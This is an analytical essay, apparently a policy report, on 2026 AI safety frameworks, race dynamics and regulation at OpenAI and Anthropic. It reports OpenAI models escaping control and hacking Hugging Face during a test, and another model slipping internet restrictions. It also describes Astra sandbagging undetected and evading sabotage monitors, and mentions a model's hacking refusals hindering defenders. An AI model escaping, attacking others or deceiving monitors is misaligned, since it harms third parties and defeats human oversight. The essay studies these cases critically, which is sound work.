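In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that unknown AI agents had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Several of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape by the same unreleased model earlier that week.

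The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models that its staff used internally and on its most advanced training runs, because it thought these carried the highest risk. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that were on its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI already had effective safeguards but was not using them where the break-in happened.

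OpenAI's framework did little to prevent such a gap. It called for safeguards before release for models rated High and during development for those rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Safeguards tied to release come too late if a model can do harm during development. The test was also unusually risky, because to measure how well a model can hack, testers have to remove the protections that would stop it from trying. Such tests therefore need better isolation and closer monitoring than ordinary research.

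Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation but argued that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. The company also complained that when its staff tried to use an AI lab's model to fight off the attack, the model's restrictions on hacking got in their way, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is the kind of side effect Sunstein warned about, since a precaution against attackers had hindered defenders.

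OpenAI admitted responsibility, but its first account did not set out everything the models had done, and other AI executives demanded more details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was "still really doing full investigation" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, five weeks after the admission. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed. A few weeks is a reasonable time for an investigation of this kind, and readers can check the company's account against the outside reports. But other developers were running similar tests in the meantime, and an early warning about the gap in monitoring could have helped them.

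### Astra reaches the Critical level

While investigating the break-in, OpenAI found that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two thresholds.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused some work on Astra |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, wider monitoring and plans to revise its framework |
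| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI chose caution when in doubt, and quickly slowed the release of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of worrying test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government.

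It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It could argue that the rule did not yet apply because it was not certain that Astra had reached the Critical level, or that the new requirements were the safeguards the rule called for. Neither argument is unreasonable, but the framework contained no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, so nobody outside the company could check whether the new requirements were strict enough.

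OpenAI paused only part of its work. Straight after the break-in, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then considered each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. By 18 August, much of the work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote of "great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which excludes the cost of delayed research.

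OpenAI also closed the gap in its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that the new system applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. For Astra, it covers all tool use, not only training and testing. The monitoring requires an extra 20% of computing power, which would be a noticeable expense for a company under pressure to cut costs.

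OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That same month, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. The comparison is weak evidence of which company was safer, because they were judging different models under different rules.

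### Was Astra safe enough to release?

By 1 September, Astra's ability was no longer in doubt. The model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials run by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser.

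OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough, and it published several comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for forbidden hacking help, disguised to get past its training, that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model tried to break into nearby systems instead of doing its task | 56% | None |
| Warnings of more serious misbehaviour in 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

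The refusal rate is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses filters, scrutinizes suspicious accounts more closely and restricts Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users. It did not publish an estimate of how often all these safeguards would fail together.

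The second test copies the circumstances of the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting targets placed near a very hard task. Astra left the targets alone every time. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested, a problem that affects all such results.

OpenAI disclosed another weakness. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without being detected. When they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes got past the company's monitors.

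This matters for the third row of the table, because a model can trigger fewer warnings either by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch. If two models each misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught one 80 times and the other 40 times, the second would seem to misbehave half as often. Much of Astra's improvement is probably real, because OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it told Astra to evade, and Astra also did better in tests that do not depend on reading its reasoning. But OpenAI had just made monitoring one of its main protections, and its new model was harder to monitor than the old one.

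OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released Astra 27 days after first announcing its doubts. The company gave up time and money, more than Anthropic had to give up in 2025. But it decided for itself what counted as sufficient while it was waiting to release the model, and it had not yet published the new version of its framework. It had also restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, before it told the public that the current version was Critical.

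The August changes had mixed results. Another research model got past OpenAI's internet restrictions in September, but the monitors caught it, a clear improvement in detection since July.

### Anthropic declares that AI is speeding up AI

Anthropic next faced the threshold for automated research, which it can reach if AI doubles the pace of progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold.

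*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the numbers in the unredacted report. At both METR and Anthropic, most researchers working on the question leaned towards thinking the threshold had not quite been reached.

Under Anthropic's 2025 approach, a result of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 would have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. The company gave Claude Opus 4 such safeguards because it could not show that the model was far enough below the relevant threshold. Under the 2026 policy, however, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling before the threshold is met. The company can reply that this pace is very hard to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's later estimate as about double the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. With a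 range that wide, a rule triggered by uncertainty might have applied for much of the year. But at this threshold the policy mostly requires better security, record-keeping and testing, which a company can start early without losing much.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on this threshold.

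| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met on 10 November, a week after saying it might soon do so. The declaration is about where the company's research is heading, not about any existing model, so it is consistent with what Anthropic had written the day before. In the documentation for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

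Relying on expectations is sensible, because progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind it has finished, and a company that waits for the scores will always act late. But outsiders then have to trust the forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected to go, and the material it had redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts of future models' results.

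Anthropic made the declaration in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The clearest account may have appeared in the prospectus partly because companies can be sued over misleading statements there. But a statement that AI may be speeding up its own development deserved a more prominent place than the risk section of a financial document.

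### What the declaration changed

The declaration activated plans that do not require Anthropic to slow down. Besides the security research, record-keeping and alignment tests listed in its policy, Anthropic intends to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

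Anthropic had already finished some of the work, such as its in-house method of getting past its own weapons filters. That is a sign of good preparation, but it also makes it hard to tell what the company did because of the threshold and what it would have done anyway.

Critics found this inadequate. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible.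 Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The Center for AI Safety made three main charges, some better supported than others. One is that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly read the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that rivals would win if the company failed. A prospectus is supposed to describe both the business and its risks, so the two messages do not prove dishonesty, though they do show how much money depends on continuing development.

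The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its policy by dropping its promise to pause, is correct. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is less fair, since an executive explained the decision to *Time*. The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, is separate from whether the company followed its framework, and settling it would require a close reading of each bill.

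Anthropic had answered similar criticism earlier in the year, when a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson replied that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the dangers. The first claim could be true without answering the critics, because even the industry's strongest safeguards may be too weak.

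### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller defence, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He admits to "many mistakes" but argues that a careful company at the front of the field can lead others towards better practices. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he now thinks developers have to slow down enough to steer safely.

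*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, at the same time, put off the main training of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and presented the company's actions as first steps towards rules that he wants Congress to adopt. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, so the delay went further than the company had led readers to expect.

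The effect of a six-week delay depends on how fast Anthropic is moving. If its progress has doubled in speed, then even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much as 92 weeks did before. Over the year, the company would still move about 1.8 times as fast as it used to. Research also continues during the delay, so the actual slowdown is smaller. Six weeks may be very useful for fixing particular security problems, but it does little to reverse the acceleration that led Anthropic to declare the threshold met.

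The delay does not show how Anthropic would behave if caution hurt it financially. The company had raised more than $81 billion from its share sale less than two weeks earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. Investors may have seen the delay as a sign of responsible management, or as too short to matter. Anthropic's commitment would be stronger if the company stated in advance which test results would extend the delay beyond January, so that the decision to resume did not depend on market sentiment or on what competitors had released by then.

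## Can one company be careful if its competitors are not?

When Anthropic delayed its next model, it also set itself a short waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic would therefore accept a delay four to six times as long if its competitors had to accept it too.

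### The case for staying in the race

Developers who warn that AI could be catastrophic often give the same reason for building it anyway. The argument runs:

1. The total risk depends on every developer.
2. If a careful company pauses, its competitors will carry on.
3. Those competitors are less careful, and a company that falls behind loses its influence over them.
4. The careful company therefore lowers the total risk more by continuing than by pausing.

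Few people would dispute that the total risk depends on what every developer does, because a pandemic would spread no matter whose model had helped to start it. It is less certain that competitors would carry on if one company held back. Governments also assume that their rivals would carry on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If officials in Beijing think the same about Washington, each government's refusal to pause gives the other a reason to refuse too.

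The weakest part of a company's argument for continuing is its claim to be more careful than its competitors, since each company judges itself. If two companies both continue because each believes it is more careful than the other, at least one is wrong.

Amodei argues that a leading company can get its competitors to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can copy the safety methods it publishes. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. But he accepts that being ahead, which gives Anthropic this influence, also speeds up the whole field and so adds to the danger.

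### When does continuing lower the risk?

Suppose developer A is careful and wants only to keep the total risk low, while developer B is less careful. The table gives made-up chances of a catastrophe.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2% | 12% |
| A continues | 6% | 10% |

A should pause if B is going to pause, but continue if B is going to continue, because the most dangerous case is B building advanced AI alone. The race argument assumes that B will continue whatever A does. The next table relaxes that assumption.

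| Assumption | Risk if A pauses | Risk if A continues | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B continues in the same way whatever A does | 12% | 10% | Continue |
| There is a 30% chance that B joins A's pause | 9% | 10% | Pause |
| B copies A's advances, so it slows down when A pauses | 8% | 10% | Pause |
| A's new models push B to cut its safety tests | 12% | 14% | Pause |

If B joins the pause with probability q, the risk from pausing is 2q + 12(1 − q) per cent, which is below 10 per cent when q is more than 20 per cent. A company that uses the race argument therefore has to show both that its competitors are less careful and that they are unlikely to pause if it does.

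Past events partly support this argument. The leading developers ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and OpenAI says its own pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But competitors have been quicker to copy less demanding precautions. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's and announced evaluators inside the company a month after Anthropic did. A company can more reasonably expect others to copy a moderate precaution than a long pause.

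Profit makes the problem harder. Suppose A would accept five more percentage points of risk in return for a lead over B. If B pauses, A now does better by continuing, because that raises the risk by only four points, from 2% to 6%. A therefore continues whatever B does. If B wants the lead even more, it also continues, and they end up with a 10% risk when both would have preferred 2%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses for the companies' situation.

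The remedy depends on which motive is stronger. A company that is only afraid of pausing alone needs good evidence that its competitors have paused, but one that would take advantage of their pause needs an enforced rule.

### How small increases add up

A company that keeps competing can justify releasing a new model on the grounds that its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist anyway, is low. This is sometimes sensible. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects hardly anyone.

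The reasoning fails when companies apply it to each other's models. Suppose two companies offer models that could help with the same kind of attack. The yearly chance of an attack is 1% if either model is available and zero if neither is. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk because the other model exists, yet the two models together account for the whole 1%.

Marginal reasoning can also let the total climb. Suppose four companies each release a model every two months, and each accepts any model that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. If the risk starts at 1% a year, then after 24 releases, or one year, it could reach:

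1% × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8%

Every release would have passed the test. A fixed baseline prevents this, and both companies already use one to define some dangerous abilities. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic defines its threshold for new kinds of weapons relative to the best AI models of 2023. Neither company uses a fixed baseline to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

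### Anthropic's conditional promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

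Anthropic replaced its old promise with three narrower ones that depend on what competitors do. It could have kept the old promise and added an exception. In the new promises, "highly capable" means that a model has reached the threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
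| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay fit the payoff table well, because a company that cares about the total risk should be careful when its competitors are careful or far behind. But the promises do not cover a close race against a competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is when safety is under most pressure. They also require good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. If Anthropic is unsure, it does not have to delay, whereas in 2025 it treated uncertainty as a reason for caution.

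The policy puts some checks on marginal reasoning. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules are useful, though Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high enough for them to apply.

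Critics doubt that a company with such a policy will ever slow down much. Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says the 14-day wait made him think he should have written 85 instead of 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous abilities. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström is right that 12 weeks is very little, but comparing the company to a single car leaves out the race argument, in which competitors keep going.

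### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI kept its general promise but added an exception. Its Preparedness Framework lets it lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

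OpenAI's clause assigns the burden of proof better than Anthropic's promises do, because OpenAI needs strong evidence before it relaxes, while Anthropic doesn't have to delay unless there is strong evidence.

Critics still objected to the clause when OpenAI published it, Fortune reported. One reckless company could give the others a reason to lower their standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective than its competitor. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. The worse its competitor behaves, the easier it is to argue that OpenAI's safeguards make little difference.

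A less prominent passage in the framework may matter more. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless competitor can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI using the exception or announcing anything. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer, so both passages may change.

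### Could developers share a limit?

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

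OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If it improves to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

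Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly, so developers could predict when they would reach a limit. But they would have to measure it on the same text, keep that text out of their training data and agree on how to divide it into units. A developer can also make a model more dangerous without improving its perplexity, by giving it better tools or more computing time per answer. Perplexity could therefore help to set the pace of development, but judging whether a model was safe enough would still require tests of particular dangers.

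The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. A strict version might already be met, since OpenAI's Astra sometimes got past the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is reasonable, because the proposal has no numbers or penalties. It would still be a real change if every developer had to prove that its safeguards worked before going past the same point.

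Many people at AI companies want some kind of coordination. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies supported a call to pace development. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, argued that survival depended on slowing down together. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry has shared requirements backed by auditors, governments or international organisations. Gizmodo reported in June that both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for an international watchdog.

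A company gives up little by supporting a shared rule that does not yet exist. On 29 September, six AI companies joined President Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

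A company that is afraid of pausing alone needs to know whether its competitors have paused. METR and other evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could check this for two of the main competitors if the terms of their access allowed it. Nobody has similar access to the leading Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

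### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law could make it hard for companies to agree to slow down, even if they trusted one another. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

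If the heads of rival companies publicly supported a slowdown, customers might sue, claiming that the similar statements amounted to an illegal agreement. They would need more evidence than the statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. But the threat of even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about safety talks.

Regulators could reassure companies by explaining which kinds of safety talks are legal. Congress could go further and exempt such talks from antitrust law, but the largest developers could then use the exemption to hold back smaller ones under the pretext of safety.

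Even without an antitrust exemption, a company can pause on its own or publish the conditions under which it would pause. Companies can usually share information about a security flaw, because doing so does not limit what anyone sells. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying even when the law would reduce competition.

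### What Europe and California require

A law avoids most of the antitrust problem and applies to careless companies as well as careful ones. The two most developed sets of rules are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | The developer defines its own risk tiers and what makes a risk acceptable, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable | The developer describes the thresholds it uses; the law sets none |
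| Disclosure | Full framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | Public framework and a public report with each new frontier model; regular summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's emergency office |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
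| Enforcement | Fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general must seek in court |

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. But the AI Act is binding, and companies that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. A $1 million fine in California is much smaller, and Anthropic raised more than 80,000 times that amount from its share sale.

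Neither set of rules fixes an acceptable level of risk, which leaves much to the company, as OpenAI's compliance document shows. OpenAI defined the risk tiers itself and still describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", without putting a number on those levels. But it records why it considers a risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong, which would give an investigator something specific to check.

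SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore legally weaken its promises because a competitor had weaker ones, though it would have to make the change public.

Supporters see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives the state ways to check their claims. The report urges California to go further by strengthening outside evaluation, making sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. The last recommendation is the most relevant to competition between companies, because current rules do more to make companies disclose an acceleration in AI research than to make them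 control it.

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Developers are still asking for binding federal rules. OpenAI wants mandatory national requirements and shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and to regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter approach that would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing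 programme before release.

A national speed limit would change the payoff table more than any promise could, because A would no longer have to fear being overtaken by an American B, though it would not restrain a B in another country. Smaller companies could also complain, with some justification, that a limit on progress protects whoever is ahead when it starts. A waiting period like Amodei's is fairer to them if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, since companies that are catching up would not have to wait.

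### Could liability or insurance do the job?

The law could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of limiting how fast they develop AI. Careless companies would then have higher expected costs, so a careful company would be at less of a disadvantage. Regulators would not have to decide in advance which safeguards were worth having.

Insurance has made other technologies safer in this way. Steam boilers kept exploding in America when the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was founded in 1866. The company sent engineers to inspect boilers, and owners who wanted cover had to fix the problems the engineers found. It had a strong reason to be thorough because it had to pay when a boiler it insured exploded.

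Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay at most $500 million a year, so it has a financial reason to prevent only a twentieth of the harm. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Victims of a smaller attack might also struggle to prove which model the attacker had used, or that the attack would have failed without it.

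The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed dealing with this by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If the developer in the example had one such accident every ten years, it would have to pay an extra $95 billion each time to make up the difference. American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the victims' losses, so legislators would have to change the rules first.

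Insurers find AI risk hard to calculate because they lack a record of accidents. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and one explosion did not cause hundreds of others. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

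Nuclear power is a closer precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must insure each site for $500 million and share the cost of further damage, up to a total of about $16 billion. In return, the law caps their liability, which critics regard as a subsidy. But because an accident at one plant costs all the operators money, each has a reason to care how safely the others run theirs. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute that inspects every plant, and the industry's own insurer requires membership.

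AI developers in a similar pool would have a financial reason to report a reckless competitor instead of using its recklessness to excuse their own. Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory, because the most reckless developer would gain most by staying out.
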